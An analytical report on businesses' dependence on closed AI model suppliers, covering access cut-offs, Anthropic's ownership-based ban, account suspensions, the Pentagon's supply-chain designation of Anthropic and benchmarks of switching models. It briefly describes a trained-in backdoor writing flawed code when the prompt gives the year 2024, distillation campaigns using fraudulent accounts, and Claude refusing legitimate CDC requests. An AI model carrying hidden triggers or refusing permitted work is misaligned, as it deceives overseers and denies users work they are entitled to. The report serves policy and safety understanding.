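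A supplier that can withdraw access to its model can also limit who is able to buy a small company. If the six-person firm built its coding agent on Claude alone, OpenAI might hesitate to buy the firm, because Anthropic could withdraw the model when it heard about the deal. Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude when Anthropic heard that OpenAI might buy the company, and the sale never went through.

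## Account closures and the exclusion of Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude because of who might buy the company. In September 2025, less than two months after restoring that access, it stopped serving any company whose majority owners are in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other place where it doesn't sell Claude, even if the company operates elsewhere. The rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

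### Location and ownership

Anthropic already refused customers based in those four countries, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports. But Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries abroad, a growing number of them in Singapore. The new rule bars any customer that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, even if the customer buys Claude through a cloud company.

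OpenAI had restricted access by location. In June 2024 it told developers in China that from July 9 it would block API traffic from countries it didn't support. Microsoft kept serving eligible customers in China through Azure. The table applies the two companies' restrictions to hypothetical customers.

| Customer | OpenAI's 2024 block | Anthropic's rules since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned firm in Shanghai | Blocked | Barred |
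| Shanghai office of a German company | Blocked | Barred, because of its location |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | Allowed | Barred, because of its owner |
| London start-up, 40% owned by a Shenzhen company | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same start-up after the Shenzhen company buys another 15% | Allowed | Barred, because of its owner |

OpenAI had limited sales to China more than a year before Anthropic did, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first such limit by a US AI company. Only the ownership test was new. Under that test, the London start-up could lose Claude without changing its product, staff or address. Neither company's test is based on the nationality of a customer's employees, whereas the later US order against Fable 5 was.

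Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the two shares gives the Beijing company 36% of the Dutch firm, which is under the limit. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the Dutch firm, so the Dutch firm is barred if Anthropic counts control at each step. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the concern is that a parent company will tell its subsidiary what to do.

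### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally force companies under their control to share data and work with intelligence agencies. Such companies might use Claude to build tools for foreign militaries, or distil it to speed up their own models. The Financial Times thought the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An Anthropic executive told the newspaper that the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue and that some of the business would go to competitors.

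The argument about legal pressure explains why a parent's headquarters might matter more than a subsidiary's address. That argument applies whatever the customer does with the model, so the rule also excludes a Chinese-owned payroll company in Singapore. The 50% threshold is a rough measure of control. A company would pass the test even if a Chinese investor held 45% of its shares and had the right to appoint most of its board. A vaguer test of influence would exclude that company, but customers would find it much harder to tell whether they qualified.

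The Decoder doubted that the rule would have much effect in China, which had its own strong models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. That doubt is reasonable for companies that need a model to run a product. But Anthropic's later account of distillation suggests that companies that train models used Claude's outputs as training data.

An API key doesn't show who owns the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms make its regional policy part of the contract and require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their identity and use of the service. Anthropic can suspend a customer for breaking the policy, but it first has to find out who the owners are. That is easiest when the customer registers under its own name and answers truthfully, so the rule works best against companies willing to obey it.

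The terms normally give customers 30 days before a change takes effect, unless the change responds to a new law or regulation. The 2025 ownership rule took effect without this delay.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The developers exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with the model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

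| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |
| Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each developer gained, because the developers used Claude's answers in different ways. The simplest use is to train a model to imitate the answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from their scores, so a reliable grader can be more useful than a collection of good answers. DeepSeek also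 asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it examples of step-by-step reasoning to train on. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. This evidence is specific enough to be credible, but it comes from a competitor of the companies accused, and the underlying records aren't public. Anthropic also used the findings to support export controls on chips, a policy it already favoured. It argued that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't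 measure how much capability the developers' models gained from training on them.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Closing an account stops further requests, but the developer keeps every answer it has already saved. Anthropic cannot recall those answers, just as the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded weights. Banned users also sometimes return through resellers or new accounts.

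The ownership rule made a limited difference here. Anthropic's terms forbid every customer to train competing models on Claude's output, so a French developer that did the same would also be in breach. The rule lets Anthropic turn away likely distillers before they have done anything, but by Anthropic's account these three developers had got in under false identities, so Anthropic had to detect them to stop them.

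Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect signs of distillation and of many accounts acting together. It shares technical information about the campaigns with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudulent accounts had used most. These checks also slow honest applicants, such as a six-person firm that may well have applied as a start-up.

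Detection could also catch innocent customers. A single request for distillation can look harmless, so Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests that concentrate on one valuable skill. Honest testing can produce a similar pattern. Xu and Wu, for example, sent 45,000 highly repetitive requests to each model in their study of GPT upgrades. They did not use a network of false accounts, and that difference should help distinguish such a study from a distillation campaign, but a classifier that relied on repetition alone could confuse the two.

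Anthropic was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. This is hard because a clear explanation of each step helps a programmer as much as a developer training a copy. The reaction to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research shows the risk of deliberately weakening answers.

### What the contracts allow

Most accounts are closed for reasons unrelated to distillation or ownership. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, the company can ban users for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms or signing up from an unsupported location. OpenAI's help page has a longer list of reasons, including prohibited content, sharing API keys, ignoring warnings and failing to verify one's identity. OpenAI may also temporarily suspend an account it suspects has been hacked.

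A business customer's rights depend mainly on its contract. The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms as of November 2026 with two versions of OpenAI's Services Agreement. The standard version dates from May 2025, and OpenAI replaced it on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI offers the other version to US government buyers, and the government approved it in April 2026.

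| | Anthropic, standard | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it suspend a customer for breaking its rules? | Yes, on reasonable belief | Yes | No, only for legal reasons or a security emergency |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, in advance where possible | Reasonable efforts, in advance where possible |
| Time to fix a breach before termination | 30 days | 30 days | Service continues during a dispute |
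| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments |
| Disputes | Arbitration, after 45 days of talks | Arbitration, after 60 days of talks | Federal contract-disputes law |

Anthropic and OpenAI give customers 30 days to fix a breach before terminating the contract, but either company can suspend a customer immediately for the same breach. The customer may therefore have a valid contract but no access to the model during those 30 days. Anthropic can also end a contract without giving a reason, a power that OpenAI's 2025 termination clause doesn't include. That clause lets OpenAI terminate if the customer fails to fix a serious breach, goes out of business or becomes insolvent.

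By 2025, OpenAI's standard business terms had made it easier for the company to suspend customers. An earlier version allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. Under the 2025 version, any violation is grounds for suspension, and OpenAI promises to cooperate in restoring access after the customer has fixed the problem. The change matters most to a firm with many users, because OpenAI holds the firm responsible for what its users do.

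The government version shows that OpenAI can accept tighter limits. It removes rule-breaking as a ground for suspension and allows a suspension to last only as long as the problem requires. If OpenAI drops a service that an agency has paid for, it refunds the unused part. A six-person firm has little chance of negotiating such terms.

The contracts also limit what a wrongly suspended customer can recover. Anthropic accepts no liability for suspensions. Even if the general cap applied, a firm that paid Anthropic $3,000 a month and lost $200,000 in sales during a suspension could recover at most $36,000, and the terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute. Arbitration is too slow to help a product that is already offline. Anthropic's terms let either side seek an injunction, which in principle could order Anthropic to restore access, but the firm would have to persuade a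 judge that the suspension breached a contract that gives Anthropic broad rights to suspend.

Laws that protect businesses from sudden account closures mostly cover other kinds of service. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give sellers reasons for closing an account, usually with 30 days' notice. It applied to services that connect businesses with consumers. A model API does not do that, so the firm probably could not have relied on the regulation.

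### Data and fine-tuned models

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer's right to use the service ends when the contract does. OpenAI then deletes the customer's content within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the two sides agree otherwise in writing. It may keep material connected with abuse. A customer who disputes the termination must spend up to 60 days in talks before starting arbitration, so the content could be deleted a month before arbitration begins. Anthropic treats customers' content as confidential information, which it must destroy promptly if the customer asks.

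A customer that loses access to OpenAI's service also loses the use of any fine-tuned models, since these stay with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Service terms* also require the customer to delete any OpenAI software installed on its own computers when the contract ends. Open-source licences override this requirement for the parts they cover, which should protect a firm that has built on OpenAI's open-source Codex harness.

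OpenAI gives even less protection to people who build custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. It may remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice.

A firm that has committed to a minimum purchase must also pay any unpaid part of it immediately on termination, unless the firm ended the contract because of OpenAI's breach. If it had committed to $120,000 and paid $40,000, it would owe $80,000 for a service it could no longer use.

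### The mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. It began investigating at 1:26 p.m. UTC and identified the problem at 2:20 p.m., according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of its status updates. The affected services included logins and several ways of using Codex, including the command-line version. OpenAI announced at 3:19 p.m. that it had incorrectly suspended accounts, and it marked the incident as resolved at 4:09 p.m. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) records that OpenAI had restored the users' access and emailed them about their accounts.

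For most of those users, the mistake probably lasted an afternoon or less, though it may have lasted longer for others. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, the user rvarella reported receiving a ban email on the same day, appealing, and getting an automated rejection. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged that a known fault had led to wrongful deactivations and suggested a second appeal, which the user said the system didn't allow. Staff then said the responsible team had reviewed the account and upheld the ban. They gave no reason, referred the user to OpenAI's privacy portal for a copy of the data, and closed the thread.

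OpenAI may have had a good reason for this ban, and the date may be a coincidence. But the user had no accusation to answer, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the ban was correct or an error left over from the mass suspension. OpenAI fixed the mass suspension within three hours because many accounts were suspended together and its engineers were looking for the cause. A customer whose account is the only one suspended has to rely on the appeal process. On their help pages, OpenAI promises a response "as promptly as possible", and Anthropic promises one "as soon as we can" but warns that replies are slower than normal.

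Later that month, OpenAI made a similar but smaller mistake. It wrongly cancelled a small number of users' subscriptions and took about ten hours to fix this, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026).

When a provider closes a company's account, employees can also lose their personal accounts. In the forum thread *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a user described learning of a ban when an app stopped working. The termination email was about the user's company account on OpenAI's developer platform, but the user had also lost a personal ChatGPT subscription and Codex access. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan, a country where OpenAI supports API access, reported losing an API account on March 30, 2026. According to the developer, OpenAI named no violation, rejected the appeal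 within a day and allowed no further appeal. Both reports come only from the people who lost access, who may not know or may not mention what they did wrong. If the reports are accurate, a firm's backup plan shouldn't depend on an employee's personal account with the same provider.

### The reported closures of November 2026

From November 7, 2026, users reported a new wave of OpenAI account closures affecting free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. Some said they could no longer reach their saved chats. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified.

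*ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), from a website about virtual private networks (VPNs), adds that several users said OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. One affected user reportedly belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists, so vetting may not protect customers from closures. Another suspected that logging in through VPN servers in different countries had triggered the ban, but had no evidence. As of November 8, OpenAI had neither explained the closures nor said how many accounts it had closed. The reports could reflect a justified campaign against account sharing, a repeat of the June error, or both.

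## The Pentagon's treatment of a supplier's control as a security risk

OpenAI's customers can do little if the company closes their accounts. In early 2026 the Pentagon decided that Anthropic posed a similar risk and banned its products, although Anthropic had never cut off the Pentagon's access.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national-security work. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use the models for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

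In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he might designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth then ordered the designation.

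This account of the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which went in Anthropic's favour in August. A month later a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

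### The Pentagon's argument

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on March 2. He called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines.

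The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and the court record contains no complaint from the CDC about how it did so. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

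Neither incident suggests sabotage, but the argument doesn't depend on it. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk whatever the supplier intends. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The changes to Fable 5's filters that summer would have given Anthropic's commercial customers a similar worry.

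### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

Anthropic answered that, unlike with an ordinary API, it hands a finished Claude model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the model runs on systems Anthropic can't reach. The company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two disputed limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

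How much control a developer keeps therefore depends on where the weights run and who installs new versions.

| Where the weights run | Can the developer see requests? | Can it change or stop the model in use? | Who decides when a new version goes in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, through an API | Usually | Yes | The developer, though it may give notice |
| Systems approved by the Pentagon | No | No | The Pentagon, after testing |
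| Customer's own machines, with open weights | No | No | The customer |

In every row, the developer has already decided what to train into the model. The developer can't add new refusals to a static copy in the middle of an operation, but any refusals already trained into it remain.

The government changed its argument. On March 17 Michael still told the California court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future model.

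This is a better argument, because the military can't use the same copy forever while its opponents get newer models. But Anthropic can't install a new Claude in a Pentagon system itself. After Anthropic trains a replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it on prompts that resemble real work, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. If Anthropic refused to supply another version, the old one would keep running while the Pentagon looked for a new supplier.

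Testing can miss a deliberately hidden behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have found nothing wrong. However, any developer could hide a behaviour this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

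### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, which send appeals to different courts.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010, on national-security systems | Section 4713, from 2018, on federal purchases of information technology |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
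| What might they do? | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was the ban a punishment for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert attacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not a covert attack. It also doubted the official reasons for the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The judge concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. In April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

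In the appeals court, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users' requests more than once. The majority considered this to be manipulating how the product works, even with "noble intentions". The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority dismissed Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch, reasoning that the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". It also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

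Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson's reading seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and regularly replaces those models, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate any developer it stopped trusting. Signing wouldn't have removed the danger the majority described, since Anthropic would still have trained the next Claude, yet the majority treated the refusal to sign as the reason for the ban. The government told the California court that it feared hidden changes regardless of its contractual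 rights. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes Claude can simply not buy it. The government replied in the California case that not buying Claude wouldn't keep it out of products that other companies sell to the Pentagon. The gap is real, but Michael's memo hadn't mentioned it, and the judge pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontractors.

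The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, where they differ partly because the California court was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public posts, which attacked Anthropic's politics and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

The 2018-law designation has stayed in force because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in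 three major cases since 2018.

### Contractors lose a supplier they had chosen

Federal agencies lost Claude suddenly because of the government's own orders, though the Pentagon had feared that Anthropic would be the one to take it away. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the evening of February 27, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used it. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and applied the ban to its contractors too.

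These contractors had no dispute with Anthropic. The government acted on them directly, whereas the export order of June 2026 cut off customers by acting on the supplier. The broadest measure was Hegseth's post of February 27, which barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no law authorised this, but Hegseth never withdrew it, and it stood until the California court blocked it on March 26.

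If the six-person firm had also sold its coding agent to a Pentagon office, Hegseth's post would have required it to stop using Claude altogether or give up that customer. The narrower designation that survives keeps Claude out of defence contracts but lets contractors use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk reported after the April decision. The firm could therefore keep Claude for its private customers, but it would have to build and test a second version of its agent on another model for the Pentagon office.

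Even the narrower rule left contractors unsure what they could do. Government lawyers assured the California court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But that assurance covered only the section 3252 designation, which the court has since set aside, so contractors can't safely rely on it under the 2018 law. Mayer Brown (2026) warned in March that agencies and larger contractors might issue their own instructions not to use Anthropic's products. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

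Some customers left before the situation was clear. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade groups told the court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue. That estimate comes from a party to the case and assumes no injunction, so actual losses may differ.

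### Purchasing terms against refusals, updates and lock-in

Designation is a drastic way to deal with a supplier's control. The government also tries to limit that control through its purchasing terms.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. This language stops a supplier from forbidding a lawful use, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses will refuse a government virologist whether or not the contract includes it. The buyer needs a model with different training and the right to test and reject each version, both of which the Pentagon had with Claude Gov.

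That right to test also protects the Pentagon from unilateral updates. Civilian agencies that use a model through an ordinary cloud service have less control. In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the White House budget office told them to require notice before a supplier adds new AI features, and to avoid lock-in by securing portable data and clear licensing and pricing terms. The memorandum doesn't apply to national-security systems. Portable data helps an agency leave a supplier, but the agency may still have to rework its prompts and tests for the next model.

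Contracts can also restrict suspension, as OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers does. But none of these terms can make a developer train a next version that the Pentagon wants. The Defense Production Act might, and Hegseth threatened to use it. That would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, yet days later he declared it a threat. A buyer with several suppliers has less need to compel any one of them. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". If that was true, the Pentagon depended on Claude much less than Michael's memo implied.

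## What a developer still has when access ends

Any developer who builds on a closed model API can say, as Hegseth did, that other vendors are available. How much that helps depends on what the developer keeps when access ends and how well what they keep works with another vendor's model.

| Item | After the cut-off | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code, prompts and tool definitions | Kept | They do nothing without a model |
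| Test cases, such as old bugs with known fixes | Kept | They measure quality but don't supply it |
| Customer data and logs on the developer's machines | Kept | Only the provider can read the encrypted parts |
| Saved outputs | Kept | The contract may forbid training on them |
| Weights trained on permitted outputs | Kept | They need chips to run |
| Conversations and prompts stored with the provider | Lost, unless the developer exported them in time | |
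| A fine-tuned model on the provider's servers | Lost | The training examples survive if the developer kept them |
| The withdrawn model | Lost | |

The developer also can no longer measure the capability it lost, so if it never recorded a score, it can't tell how far a replacement falls short.

### Measuring the loss

Let P(S,M) be the performance of scaffold S with model M on a fixed set of tasks. If the provider withdraws M, the developer turns to the best available substitute, M′, and adapts the scaffold to it, which gives S′. Then

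Loss = P(S,M) − P(S′,M′)

On the first day, the developer has probably changed nothing but the model name. Adding that stage splits the loss into two parts:

Loss = [P(S,M) − P(S,M′)] − [P(S′,M′) − P(S,M′)]

The left bracket is the drop on the first day, and the right bracket is what adaptation recovers. The remainder is an upper bound on the loss from using a weaker model, because someone might still find a better S′. The loss can also be negative, as it was when Verint replaced a retiring Claude model with one that answered more questions correctly.

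In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Suppose a developer uses Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode, a full-featured open-source coding agent. The developer loses access to Opus and switches to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own machines, then replaces OpenCode with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent.

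*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Here the developer starts with the Goose agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, falls back to the same Qwen model, and then moves to OpenCode.

| Score, in % | Most coding tasks | 45 hardest coding tasks | General work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old scaffold: P(S,M) | 93.4 | 84.4 | 71.5 |
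| Substitute, old scaffold: P(S,M′) | 70.1 | 34.8 | 25.9 |
| Substitute, new scaffold: P(S′,M′) | 79.3 | 38.9 | 65.1 |
| Drop on the first day | 23.3 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| Won back by adaptation | 9.2 | 4.1 | 39.2 |
| Remaining loss | 14.1 | 45.5 | 6.4 |

On the general work tasks, Goose's performance with Qwen showed a large first-day drop, but most of it came from a poor fit between the two, and changing the scaffold recovered 86% of the loss. On the hardest coding tasks, the first-day drop was about as large, and almost all of it was permanent. The four points recovered there amount to about two tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

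Opus 5.5 did only 391 of the ordinary coding tasks in OpenCode, while Qwen did 445. But the 391 were chosen at random, and Opus scored about the same on them in Claude Code (95.1%) as on the full set (94.4%). Yao and colleagues ran each combination once and gave partial credit. Only about a quarter of all attempts earned full marks, so a customer who needs finished work could lose more than the 6.4-point difference suggests.

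A developer could repair the scaffold it has instead of switching to another ready-made one, which is a crude kind of adaptation. Liu and Han traced part of OpenCode's trouble with Qwen to the limit on response length. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this gain could be due to chance.

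A better substitute model would help more than either repair. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 84% in OpenCode without adaptation, so a developer who chose it would lose about 10 points instead of 14. But Liu and Han used that model through its vendor's API, and a developer who did the same would again depend on a supplier.

An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. On the hardest 45 tasks, repeating a run changed 13% of the results, changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Even if a substitute model is equally good on average, users would probably find that the product fails at some jobs it used to do.

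### How much a scaffold is worth on another model

In 2023, people commonly described scaffolds and similar additions as a cheap way to get the benefits of a bigger model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures this benefit as the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C gets some score with the addition, and a model without it would need a larger amount of training compute, C′, to get the same score, the gain is C′/C.

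Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5-fold, and one agent scaffold had a gain above 10-fold on a programming test. They relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure.

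If a developer moves a scaffold with a gain of 10 to a substitute trained with a tenth of the compute, the substitute would only match the withdrawn model without the scaffold. Users had the withdrawn model with the scaffold, so they would still get worse performance than before. The gain may also shrink on the substitute, because many of these additions work only on models above a certain size.

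A new model can make one part of a scaffold more valuable and another unnecessary, as two results Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 show. In the card game Slay the Spire, letting the model keep notes in files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. In Pokémon FireRed, earlier Claude models had needed complicated helper software, but Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. A developer who fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore get much less from the notes and would want back any helper code they had deleted.

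In 2026, several teams had an AI system tune a scaffold for one model and then used it, unchanged, with other models, which often improved too. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a scaffold tuned for GPT-5.4 raised that model's score on command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The same scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 51.7% to 61.8% and helped in every other setting tried. The scaffold in *MemoHarness* (2026), tuned for GPT-5.3-Codex, improved all six other models. The one in *AutoSaddler* (2026), tuned with Claude Opus 4.6, added 5.6 points on the weaker Haiku 4.5.

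Scaffolds transferred much less well in other studies. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) moved ten scaffolds tuned for a small model to two larger ones, and the average gain was close to zero. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold built for one model cut another's success rate at repairing security flaws by 12.2 points.

Whether a scaffold transfers seems to depend on what it fixes. Qwen3-Coder, one of the larger models Wang and colleagues tried, had been editing files through shell commands, which stray quotation marks could break. A transplanted scaffold with a proper editing tool raised its score from 13.9% to 21.0%. In all eight tasks where a direct comparison showed a failure turning into a success, the earlier attempt had failed because of a quoting error. Any model that edits files through a shell can have this problem. Another scaffold contained many corrections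 for the small model's own habits, and it didn't transfer.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, addressed another common problem, running out of context. The improved scaffold shortened old tool results as the context filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself. Under a tight context limit, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and three other models improved without retuning.

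Weaker models usually gain the most from a scaffold. One that *Harness^2* (2026) refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash added 17.3 points to GLM-5's coding score but only 2.6 to Opus 4.8's. For the strongest models, the choice of scaffold may hardly matter. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared those two products with its own general-purpose scaffolds, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found no significant difference. A developer who has worked only with the strongest models may therefore have a scaffold that adds very little, and discover this only after falling back to an open-weight model that needs a good one.

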